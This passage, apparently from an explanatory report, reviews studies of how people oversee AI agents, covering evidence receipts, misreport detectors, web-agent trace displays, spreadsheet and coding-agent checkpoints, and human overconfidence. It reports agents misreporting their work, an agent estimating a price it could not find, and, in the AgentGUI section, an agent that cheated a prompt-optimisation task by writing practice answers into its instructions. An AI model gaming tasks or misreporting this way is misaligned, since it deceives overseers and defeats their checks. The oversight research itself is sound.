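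A link can also point to the wrong place, such as yesterday's test run. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, guard against this with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from text, and it changes if the text does. Each receipt ties a claim to its exact position in the agent's answer, the passage it cites, the version of the source and the series of actions that came before. When they swapped parts between receipts, their checking program detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. The method assumes that the software recording the log is trustworthy.

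A link can be intact even when the evidence doesn't support the claim. Hu and colleagues also tried a simple rule that accepts a claim if it shares at least half its words with the cited passage, and it accepted all 16 claims they had designed to fool it. By this rule, "the tests for the sales export pass" would support "the tests for the invoices pass", because only a couple of words differ. They therefore report separately whether the link is intact and whether the evidence supports the claim. Checking support is harder to automate, especially in long tasks. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of methods for tracing evidence, explains that evidence may pass through summaries, memory notes and other agents before it reaches a claim, and describes reliable tracing through all of these as an unsolved problem.

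Language models can detect misreports better than word matching can. Yang and colleagues built a detector in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compares each claim with the records, using a checklist based on the misreports they had studied. It found 87 per cent of the claims the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. Without the checklist, the same model found 60 per cent. Nobody has yet tested whether such alarms lead developers to make better decisions.

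Zhang and colleagues built a program that shows the pages behind a web agent's answer, with the relevant parts highlighted. In a study with 14 participants, people who reached the correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with the program, compared with 168 seconds with ordinary source links. Participants also felt more confident with the program. They answered correctly in 82.1 per cent of trials with it and 75.0 per cent with ordinary links, but that difference could easily be chance in such a small study.

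All these links start from something the agent chose to report. In the date change, the claim about the export would link to the altered line, and the claim about the tests would link to a real test run. Both links would be correct, but the developer still wouldn't learn about the invoices, because the report contained no claim about them.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should also list what remains unchecked. An agent can do this only if it notices what it hasn't checked, and the agent in the online shop didn't. A program could list everything that uses the changed function and remove whatever the tests covered, without relying on the agent's judgement. For the date change, that would have left only the invoices.

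## Checking a web agent's finished work

A developer can check some of a coding agent's work by running the program. A web agent, which operates a browser, often leaves only an answer, such as a price or a name, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people make this decision and which displays help them.

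All three used Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft Research that shows much of its work. Before the agent starts, the user can read and edit its plan. While it works, one side of the screen lists the steps of the plan, the individual actions and a summary of each group of actions. The other side shows the live browser and a series of screenshots, and clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. A final summary gives the answer.

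Almost all of this work is within the user's horizon of observation if the user is willing to read and click. The studies therefore show what can still go wrong when a user can inspect most of what the agent did.

### A pizza, some tuna recipes and an aquarium

Twelve employees of a large technology company took part in the first study. They were familiar with agents but hadn't used Magentic-UI. Each gave it three tasks to run at the same time, because the researchers wanted to see how people manage with divided attention. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

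| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save an alphabetical list of all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 12 | 10 |

These results are for the person and the agent together, so a wrong result means the person didn't correct the agent's mistake. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so 16 wrong results out of 31 isn't an estimate of how often web agents fail in ordinary use.

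In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log on the screen listed three items as added to the cart. The participant read and believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two items.

Even a perfect action log might not have shown whether the item was added, because a scaffold can correctly record a click on "Add to cart" that the restaurant's website ignored. The participant would have had to check the cart itself but, unlike the evaluator on a ship, had three tasks running and no particular reason to compare the cart with the log.

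The agent's errors on the aquarium question were less obvious. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

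Some participants noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One realised that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it". This person had met all four of Seifert and Hutchins's conditions for detecting an error, but acting on it also required deciding that it was worth following up.

Many participants found the text and screenshots too long and repetitive. They wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, which made the length a bigger problem. One said it was hard to go back and find a point in the run after missing it.

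### A flowchart, a paragraph and a checklist

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows, with a larger box around any repeated group.
- The citation display was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
- The specification display was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For a train fare on a Friday, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday trains.

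The researchers made these displays by hand, so they were testing the designs and not a program that could produce them. All three displays highlighted the relevant details on the screenshots. The full Magentic-UI trace was also available.

Twelve employees took part, eight of them from the first study. They imagined that they had given the agent a question and come back after it finished. With each display, they judged two wrong answers and one right one, and could reply that there wasn't enough information to tell. They also ranked the displays, with 1 as the best.

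| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer | Average preference rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds | 2.75 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds | 2.08 |

On average, participants liked the full trace least, giving it a mean rank of 3.00. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the trace ranked first, with a mean of 2.00. Participants seem to have wanted the detail available without wanting to read it.

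The specification display may have done best partly because each display had its own questions, and the errors in the specification set were easier to spot. One wrong answer in that set was that no gym within 200 metres of a Manhattan park offered classes before 7 a.m., which a sceptical person might doubt without any help. One in the flowchart set was a link to the wrong files for the dog genome, which few people would easily recognise as wrong. The researchers also accepted "not enough information" as a correct reply for some of the wrong answers, including both wrong answers in the citation set.

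Participants also turned to the full trace more often with the specification display (eight times) than with the flowchart (four) or the citations (two). One participant found that the specification display's checklist broke up the context, and ended up going through the whole run. The extra reading may have improved that display's score, and it probably explains some of the extra time.

Before each check, participants estimated how long they would take to do the task themselves. Their estimates averaged between 7 and 8 minutes, and the checks averaged between 6.5 and 9 minutes. An agent saves a user little time if checking its answer takes as long as finding it, although an ordinary check would be quicker because these times include thinking aloud and typing a reason.

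### The same number of errors caught, with more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification checklist to the full trace. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it had found too little information, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. Clicking an icon beside an item scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot. The screen also showed a short summary and links to the original websites.

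Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with something close to the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers varied which questions went with which display and which display came first. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. They replied yes or no, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

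They judged 35 of 48 answers (73 per cent) correctly with the ordinary display and 37 of 48 (77 per cent) with the new one. The numbers of judgements in the next table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| Judgement | Ordinary display: number | Average confidence | New display: number | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer caught | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
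| Wrong answer missed | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Right answer accepted | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Right answer rejected | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | None |

Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting two right answers that they would otherwise have rejected. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one.

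The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary display, participants were less sure on average when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than when they accepted a right one (5.05), so a user who felt unsure had good reason to look again. With the new display, the averages were 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones, so participants could no longer use their confidence to judge whether to accept an answer.

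### What a Hedges' g of −0.65 means

The researchers report these differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary around their average. For two separate groups of results,

*g* = *J* × (*M*₂ − *M*₁) / *s*

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages with the ordinary and new displays, and *s* is the standard deviation of the two groups combined. *J* is a small correction, because the uncorrected ratio tends to be too large in small samples. It is approximately 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9) for *N* results in total.

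The difference in average time to catch an error is 229.6 − 270.8, or −41.2 seconds. The combined standard deviation is about 61.7 seconds, so the ratio is −0.67. With 26 results, *J* is 0.97, which gives a *g* of −0.65. The minus sign means people caught errors faster on average with the new display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

With an effect of this size, the times for the two displays overlap a lot. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen catch with the new display would be quicker than one with the ordinary display about two times in three.

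With so few participants, the true effects could be very different:

| Effect of the new display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to catch an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy over all answers | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for time includes zero, so the data are consistent with a large saving or none. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so "no meaningful effect on accuracy" doesn't prove that the display makes no difference. With 13 of 24 errors caught in each condition, a rough calculation allows for a true improvement or decline of up to about 28 percentage points.

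Only the interval for confidence when missing an error excludes zero, and it does so by 0.01. The paper gives nine such effects, and if there were no real difference in any of nine independent comparisons, at least one interval would still exclude zero by chance about a third of the time. People also made several judgements each, which contain less information than the same number from different people. The comparison covers only missed errors, which may have involved different people and questions with each display.

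A small study can still show that a mistake happens, as when one participant trusted the log about the pizza order, and people's explanations of their judgements can suggest why. Estimating how often such mistakes happen would take many more participants, and not only employees of one technology company. The participants also knew that their job was to look for errors, and several said they would put in less effort in everyday life.

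### When the steps look sensible

People who accepted a wrong answer in the second study often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think that displays emphasising the overall process encourage this overreliance, and the flowchart's low score fits that explanation.

A question from the third study shows why a sensible process is weak evidence that an answer is correct. The agent had to work out how much four adults and a student would save with annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art if they visited five times. A good plan is to look up the ticket and pass prices, multiply and subtract. The agent answered $195, but the correct answer was $265. If an agent copies one price wrongly, the plan still looks right and the arithmetic is still correct.

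Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, because these checks had a clear result. They could then miss an error elsewhere. In Seifert and Hutchins's terms, this is mainly a problem of perspective. Someone who asks "Would I have done it this way?" is judging the plan and may not notice a mistake in carrying it out, even when it is on the screen.

A summary can leave out details the user needs to check the agent's work. "Found the ticket prices," for example, doesn't show which page the agent used or whether it estimated a price. The user can open the details, but has no reason to if the summary sounds fine. A full list of actions includes this information but takes more attention than most people will give it. The researchers therefore kept the full trace in their final design and used the checklist to guide people through it.

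Participants also needed background knowledge to question a result. In the aquarium task, they had to know or suspect that residents pay a different price. The list of assumptions was meant to supply such knowledge, and participants in the second study praised it. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found, and which other sources it could have used. One participant in the third study pointed out that they could check individual facts, but not whether the search had been complete.

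It would have been useful to display the assumption behind the online shop's date change that only the sales export used the date function. In the study, though, the researchers wrote the list by hand.

The green ticks could also mislead. The researchers based them on the agent's own trace, so the display ticked a requirement if the trace falsely stated that the agent had met it. By that rule, the pizza order would have got a tick for having three items in the cart. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the higher confidence, but they didn't test a version without ticks.

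Seeing the agent's process helped some people find errors, so hiding it altogether isn't a good solution. One question asked for hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant compared the flowchart of the agent's steps with the question and saw that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) offers separate evidence that people find reasoning persuasive even when they have grounds to doubt it. In its experiment, people agreed with an AI's recommendation 88.7 per cent of the time without seeing its reasoning, and 90.7 per cent after reading a long explanation. In another phase, the researchers told participants that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information that they had. Agreement was lower overall, but the long explanation still raised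 it from 77.3 to 81.7 per cent. A short explanation had nearly the same effect.

### Opening the pages behind an answer

HANSEL, a program by Zhang and colleagues, displays the pages behind a web agent's answer. It opens live copies of them with the agent's search terms and filters already in place. In one example, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park. The user can see the wrong place name on the page and correct it there, without setting up the search again.

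This saves attention because the program picks out fewer than half of the pages the agent visited. A language model selects the pages, and in a test on 96 tasks it missed 14 per cent of those the researchers had marked as evidence.

The 14 participants in the user study each checked eight answers, four of them wrong. They alternated between HANSEL and a display with ordinary source links, both of which included the agent's step-by-step trace. They had to submit the correct answer themselves, so noticing that the agent was wrong wasn't enough.

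As in the third Magentic-UI study, people were quicker with the new display, but it was unclear whether they were more accurate. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with source links. Across all tasks, their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 with links. The difference in confidence is much clearer than the one in the Magentic-UI study and very unlikely to be due to chance.

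HANSEL is therefore consistent with the earlier result. It gives stronger evidence that a better display can save time and make people feel surer. Some of the increase in confidence may have been justified, but Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong submissions, so the study can't show whether people also became more confident in their mistakes.

The screen recordings suggest that people saved time with HANSEL partly because they did less searching of their own. With source links, people often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser, and they started there in 10 of the 42 trials they got right. With HANSEL, they never started there, and they finished half of their 46 correct trials without opening an outside browser. A fresh search takes longer, but it can turn up a page that the agent never visited or that the program left out. Zhang and colleagues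 noticed that some participants used the evidence as a starting point for their own checks, while others only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions.

Attaching evidence to an answer doesn't always make people more confident in it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that links claims to evidence when a language model answers questions about academic papers. Participants trusted the model less with this display than with an ordinary one, but their confidence and how much they relied on the answers did not differ significantly. This may be because the links reassured some people and showed others the model's errors. Neither trust nor confidence reliably indicates whether a display helps people reject wrong answers, so designers have to measure that directly.

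### Finding a fact in a long run

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could find out what an agent had done during a run of 19 to 40 minutes. The paper's program draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Clicking on a desk opens the agent's activity, the files it produced, the commands it ran and a chart of how it spent its time.

Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and a similar number about a different run in an existing dashboard for the same kind of agent. The questions covered details such as how long each step took and what the output files contained. Both programs contained the same categories of information, and participants had instructions on where to look.

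Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. They answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the dashboard, although one very low dashboard score accounts for some of that gap. They also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

The participants looked up facts about the run and were not asked to judge whether the agent had done the task properly. The questions directed their attention to the right part of the information. The study therefore measures access to that information, and the gains in both speed and accuracy need not contradict the Magentic-UI result.

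In one run, the agent's job was to improve the instructions for a model that answers medical exam questions. The agent wrote the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, which broke the rules of the task. The model's score rose to 100 per cent on the practice questions but was 42 per cent on the real test. Someone could correctly report how long the agent spent on each step and which files it wrote without noticing that it had cheated.

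AgentGUI would still help a person who already suspected a problem, because they could find the relevant file sooner. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask participants how confident they were, so their study neither supports nor weakens the finding that confidence can rise without accuracy.

### Code that passes its checks

A larger study found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy among people checking a coding agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a set of automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as a mistake that appeared only with unusual input. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

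Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. The study didn't compare different displays, so it can't show what caused the confidence, but a passed check may reassure people much as a green tick or a sensible plan does.

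Beginner programmers fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents had no clear effect. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they did not, although part of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups are small and the tasks weren't equally difficult, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

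Halfway through, participants saw how their first three programs had performed. They fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects before this and 51 per cent afterwards, though by then they had also had more practice. Their average confidence hardly changed, moving from 4.17 to 4.09.

Participants were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked than whether they had succeeded. Sixteen fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point more thorough on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. Dissanayake and colleagues found that these ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, since people who generally gave high ratings didn't check more than others. A person about to accept an agent's work may therefore learn more by asking whether they have checked it as carefully as usual than by asking how sure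 they feel.

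## Taking part while the agent works

Most people in these studies judged work that an agent had already finished. If an agent misreads the request early, everything it does afterwards may depend on that misreading, and a reviewer has to work backwards from the result to find it. A user who takes part during the run could catch the mistake when it happens, but has to give the agent attention they may have hoped to give something else.

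Developers already do some of this. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the developers interviewed described spot checks and rules of thumb more than full reviews.

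Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three systems, including Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better with a person involved than alone. But these comparisons don't show whether the person should take part during the run or check the result afterwards.

### A column of prices in PISTA

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested user involvement during a run using PISTA, an agent that works in a panel beside an ordinary Microsoft Excel sheet. PISTA stops after each significant step so that the user can inspect or change what it did.

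One task in their study used a sheet of orders, with the quantity of each product in each row, and a sheet of prices. Participants had to get the agent to fill in a column of total prices, summarize how the costs were distributed and colour the cells according to a rule.

Before PISTA changes the sheet, it shows the steps it plans to take and a list of decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. The user can add, remove or reword items on this list.

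Suppose the user starts the run without thinking about missing prices. PISTA writes a formula that multiplies each quantity by its price and adds the results, but counts a missing price as zero. An order for two lamps at $20 each and one chair with no listed price comes to $40, which would look as plausible as any other total in a finished sheet.

PISTA stops here before going on to the summary. The panel shows the formula, an explanation of it, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask a question about the step, or click Edit and write a correction such as "leave the total blank if a price is missing".

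The summary and the colours depend on the totals, so PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the original version. The user can switch between the two and compare them. Sabouri and colleagues added branches after testing an earlier version of PISTA with eight people, five of whom hesitated to edit a step because they couldn't predict what else would change.

In the same trial, very small steps disrupted people's work, and very large ones were hard to check. PISTA therefore stops when it changes data or a calculation, or makes a choice that affects later steps.

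If one formula fills 500 cells, the user sees the formula once instead of 500 highlighted cells. This makes the spreadsheet a more open tool. Like the nomogram on a ship's bridge, it shows both the answer and how someone got it.

### Fuller explanations, similar results

Twelve graduate students and four financial analysts took part in the main study. Each did one task with PISTA and another with a baseline, which was the same agent without PISTA's added features. The baseline changed the sheet directly and wrote a summary at the end. Each task had five scored parts.

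| Average per session | Baseline | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed | 50% | 53% |
| Problems detected | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Relevant points in the participant's explanation | 2.94 | 4.38 |
| Words in each prompt | 27.6 | 12.9 |

The difference in completed parts is about one extra part in every seven sessions. The paper reports statistically significant differences for the explanations and prompt length, but not for completed parts or detected problems. Participants also sent fewer prompts with PISTA than with the baseline. The baseline average was 4.00, while the paper gives the PISTA average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another.

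To measure understanding, the researchers asked participants to explain what the agent had done and why. They counted each mention of a step, a formula, a particular cell, an error or the reason for a change. Participants mentioned more of these after using PISTA, but the count doesn't measure whether their explanations were right. PISTA had also just shown them explanations and formulas, so they may have repeated some of what they had read. Asking them to predict the total for a new order would have been a stricter test.

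The count of detected problems includes some that PISTA itself pointed out. Five participants reported that the opening list of decisions flagged discrepancies they would have missed. This is a benefit, but it doesn't show that people became better at noticing errors on their own.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better ways of reviewing finished work aren't enough. Their comparison can't separate the effect of the stops from that of the step-by-step explanations, because the baseline lacked both. They could have given another group the same formulas and explanations after the agent had finished. If that group had understood just as much, the formulas and explanations would account for the better understanding, and the stops might be unnecessary.

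Participants also trusted PISTA more, and one said they therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. The researchers argue that people who have inspected each step have better grounds for trust. That may be true of some participants, but nearly half of the task parts were incomplete or wrong. The researchers also didn't compare people's trust in correct work with their trust in mistakes.

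The paper also doesn't report how long people took, so it can't show how much time the extra involvement added. The participants were aged 21 to 31, and most used language models often. A financial expert had judged that each task could be done in 15 minutes. People who stop to read every formula during a 15-minute study task may not do so for a whole afternoon at work.

### Going back to an earlier step

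A coding agent may take many more steps than PISTA did in these tasks, and the user may not notice a problem until long after it began. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who regularly used coding agents. When an agent went off course, these users could let it continue and risk the error spreading, or restart it and lose the good work it had done.

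The researchers built VibeTrace, an addition to the coding agent OpenCode, so that users could return to an earlier step and continue from there. While the agent works, VibeTrace draws a chart of its actions, with arrows from each action to those that follow from it. Icons distinguish types of action, such as reading, editing and running commands, and failed actions are red. Clicking an action opens its original record.

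To make a correction, the user selects an action and starts a new branch from there. The agent keeps the work it did up to that point and continues with the new instruction. The old branch stays on the chart for comparison.

In one example, a user asked for a web page comparing two designs for a chat program, and two subagents researched one design each. The chart showed three failures in the second subagent's work. In one, a search service temporarily refused a request, which was harmless because later searches succeeded. The other two happened because the subagent had no tool for writing files. It first tried to put all its notes into a single command, which was too long, and then tried to use the missing tool.

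The user found the failures through the chart, but he learned their common cause from a summary at the end of the run. He would still need to check that summary against the failed actions.

Another user asked for a web application that suggests meals. The agent chose a visual style without consulting him. He went back to the point just before it started building, which kept the earlier discussion of features, and told it to agree on the design with him first. It then asked him several questions, and he liked the new version better.

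VibeTrace also turned this correction into a reusable instruction, and the agent asked about the design before starting a later project. The branch saved the user from repeating the discussion, but he had noticed the original problem only after the agent delivered a finished application, so the agent had already spent time building a version he didn't want.

In the first of the evaluation's three parts, 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about recorded runs. They answered 95 per cent correctly in an average of 44 seconds with VibeTrace's chart, compared with 76 per cent in 100 seconds with OpenCode's ordinary log. This is good evidence that the chart helps people find errors and their causes in a record, but the participants could not intervene in the runs.

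In the second part, eight experienced users worked with VibeTrace on two live tasks. They gave it an average of 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and six of them spent most of their time on the chart. The sessions didn't compare VibeTrace with another display, so they don't show whether it helped people correct more errors or correct them sooner.

The third part tested the reusable instructions on 20 programming problems, with five runs of each. The agent solved an average of 65 per cent without the instructions and 68 per cent with them, a difference of about half a problem per run. It also processed 23 per cent less input text when it had the instructions.

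A program simulating a user gave the feedback behind these instructions. When automatic tests showed that the agent had failed, the program restarted it from an earlier point with a standard hint to look more carefully for the cause. The simulated user was therefore always told when the agent was wrong, whereas people in the other studies had difficulty recognizing this.

### Avoiding problems and correcting them

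Supervision can prevent an agent's mistakes or help people correct them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. Their experiment, with 48 participants, compared four ways of supervising agents that click and type on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

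The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected how well they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but people didn't become correspondingly better at stopping the rest.

The overall benefit can still be large. Suppose an agent without a plan takes a problematic action in 40 of 100 tasks, and users correct half of these, leaving 20. With a plan, the agent takes such an action in only 20 tasks. If users still correct half, 10 remain, so the number of uncorrected problems falls by half even though users are no better at correcting them.

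A plan probably helps because the user can clear up a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. Once the agent is running, the user has to recognise a problem while the screen changes. Chen and colleagues found that a stop button wasn't enough, because whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement. The pilots in Norman's fuel-leak case had similar difficulty recognising a problem from the turning control wheel.

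If the same pattern holds for spreadsheets, PISTA's opening list of decisions may prevent more mistakes than people can correct at its later stops. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants rated no strategy best on every measure, and differences in trust depended on the context.

### When the agent is faster than its reader

On the Navy ships, people took the bearings and drew the lines, so their colleagues could usually follow the work as it happened. But an agent can produce steps faster than a person can read them.

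Suppose an agent takes a step every 5 seconds and a person needs 20 seconds to read one. After ten minutes, the agent has finished a task of 120 steps and the person has read 30. If the agent made a mistake at step 40, the person won't finish reading that step until more than three minutes after the run ends. By then, the agent may have based the remaining 80 steps on the mistake.

The agent could wait for the person to read each step, but then the task would take 50 minutes instead of 10. If the agent needs *a* seconds per step and the person needs *r* seconds to read it, waiting makes the task 1 + *r*/*a* times as long. Doubling the agent's speed would only reduce the total to 45 minutes, because the person would still spend 40 minutes reading.

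People supervising agents on websites have described this difficulty. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines websites designed to manipulate their users, for example with hidden terms or unfavourable defaults. Participants saw the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its actions in a browser on the other. Eight of them described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the browser changed so quickly.

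Attention can also fall during a short programming task. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers, with experience ranging from less than a year to more than ten years, use an agent called Cline. The engineers asked Cline for a script that would find an Excel file containing a sheet called "dashboard" and copy its data into a new file.

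Cline proposed a plan, then wrote and ran the code once the engineer approved. Three of the engineers looked through the files in the folder before starting, then read the planning conversation carefully. While Cline worked, two engineers looked elsewhere in the room. The study's title comes from what another engineer said on seeing the results. At the end, the engineers mainly checked whether the new Excel file looked right.

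They then answered questions without looking back at the screen. None of them knew how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did. The second result is more worrying. A competent engineer might have no reason to count functions, but someone who can't explain part of a script will have trouble recognising when that part is wrong.

The study was very small, with one task and no comparison group, and the script wasn't part of the engineers' own work. They might have paid more attention if they had needed to maintain it. Checking the result also worked in one case. An engineer noticed inconsistencies in the output and gave Cline clearer instructions until it fixed them.

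Keeping people busy doesn't necessarily keep them attentive. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user only wrote "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Another had watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. A third had checked the work at first, but stopped after deciding the system was doing a good job.

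An agent that waits for approval after every step can make sure that someone clicks, but not that they read what they are approving. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong advice when the design forced them to think, but preferred less demanding designs, even though they performed worse with them. Many users may therefore turn off the approval stops if they can.

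### Approving the plan

One compromise is to ask for the user's attention before the run and let the agent work alone during it. The engineers using Cline concentrated most during planning, so people seem willing to give their attention then. This compromise also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that plan-based strategies reduced the number of problematic actions.

However, a person can approve a bad plan. Sabouri and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled users. Even a good plan can't include what the agent hasn't discovered yet. For the date change in the online shop, a plan to find the date code, edit it and run the export tests would have looked fine. The agent found the connection with the invoices only when it searched the files.

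### Stopping at checkpoints

Another compromise is for the agent to stop a few times during the run. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked waiting until the end to check the work. Six were unsure when to look, even when they could take control at any time. One felt that they might as well do the task themselves if they had to check every step.

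When these people found a mistake, they usually read the run from the beginning to locate it, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. Zhou and colleagues used this pattern in a mathematical model that calculates when the agent should stop for a check. A check takes time, but the longer the agent continues after a mistake, the more work it has to redo.

Suppose an agent takes 30 steps of 20 seconds each and makes a mistake at step 12. Each check takes the user 15 seconds, and the user spots the mistake at the first check after it happens. The table leaves out the time needed to locate the mistake and check the redone work.

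| When the user checks | Time spent checking | Time spent redoing steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 15 seconds | 380 seconds | 395 seconds |
| After every 10 steps | 45 seconds | 180 seconds | 225 seconds |
| After every step | 450 seconds | 20 seconds | 470 seconds |

Checking every ten steps is quickest here. If the agent had made no mistake, checking once at the end would have been quicker, so the best number of checks depends on how often the agent goes wrong. The model estimates the expected time for different arrangements of checks and selects the quickest.

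In an experiment with 48 participants, tasks took an average of 13.54 per cent less time with checkpoints chosen by the model than with a single check at the end. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints. So taking part during a run doesn't always make a task longer, at least when agents make mistakes that people can find and correct.

That saving depends on people recognising the mistake at the checkpoint. If they approve it, the agent continues from the mistake and they have gained nothing from the pause. They may also be less inclined to look at that part of the work again. Better agents would also reduce the saving, because more of the checks would be on work that was already correct.

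### Approving only certain actions

An agent can also stop only before actions that could cause harm or are hard to undo. Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, asked the user for approval before actions such as placing an order. This takes little of the user's attention, since a shopping task may include many clicks but only one order.

Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* were frustrated that agents still chose between several valid options without consulting them. For example, a website might select an expensive delivery service by default, and the agent might accept it several screens before the order. When approving the purchase, the user can catch this only by noticing one line among the other details.

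Some participants stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms and conditions. This protected them from some manipulation even when they hadn't recognised it, but stopping also meant abandoning the task.

The date change in the online shop wouldn't have triggered an approval rule for purchases, deletions or e-mails, because the agent only edited one line of code. PISTA's rule of stopping when a calculation changes is closer to what the developer needed. To prevent the mistake, the agent would have had to stop before the edit and show the developer both places that used the date function, and the developer would have had to realise that the invoices mustn't change.

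## A biology laboratory, and colleagues who do not see the agent's session

A colleague who deals with customers' bills might have stopped the online shop's date change, but only the developer saw the agent's session. Most agent sessions are private, and colleagues usually see only the finished result. On a ship's bridge, by contrast, several people hear a correction and may learn from it.

In one biology laboratory, a team reviews agents' records together. Its work gives some idea of what a group can find.

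### A team that tests agents on fruit-fly data

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. They sat in on meetings and took notes while biologists and computer scientists tested how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, did ordinary research tasks. The names in their account, such as Ryo for the lead researcher and Rachel for the project's supervisor, are pseudonyms.

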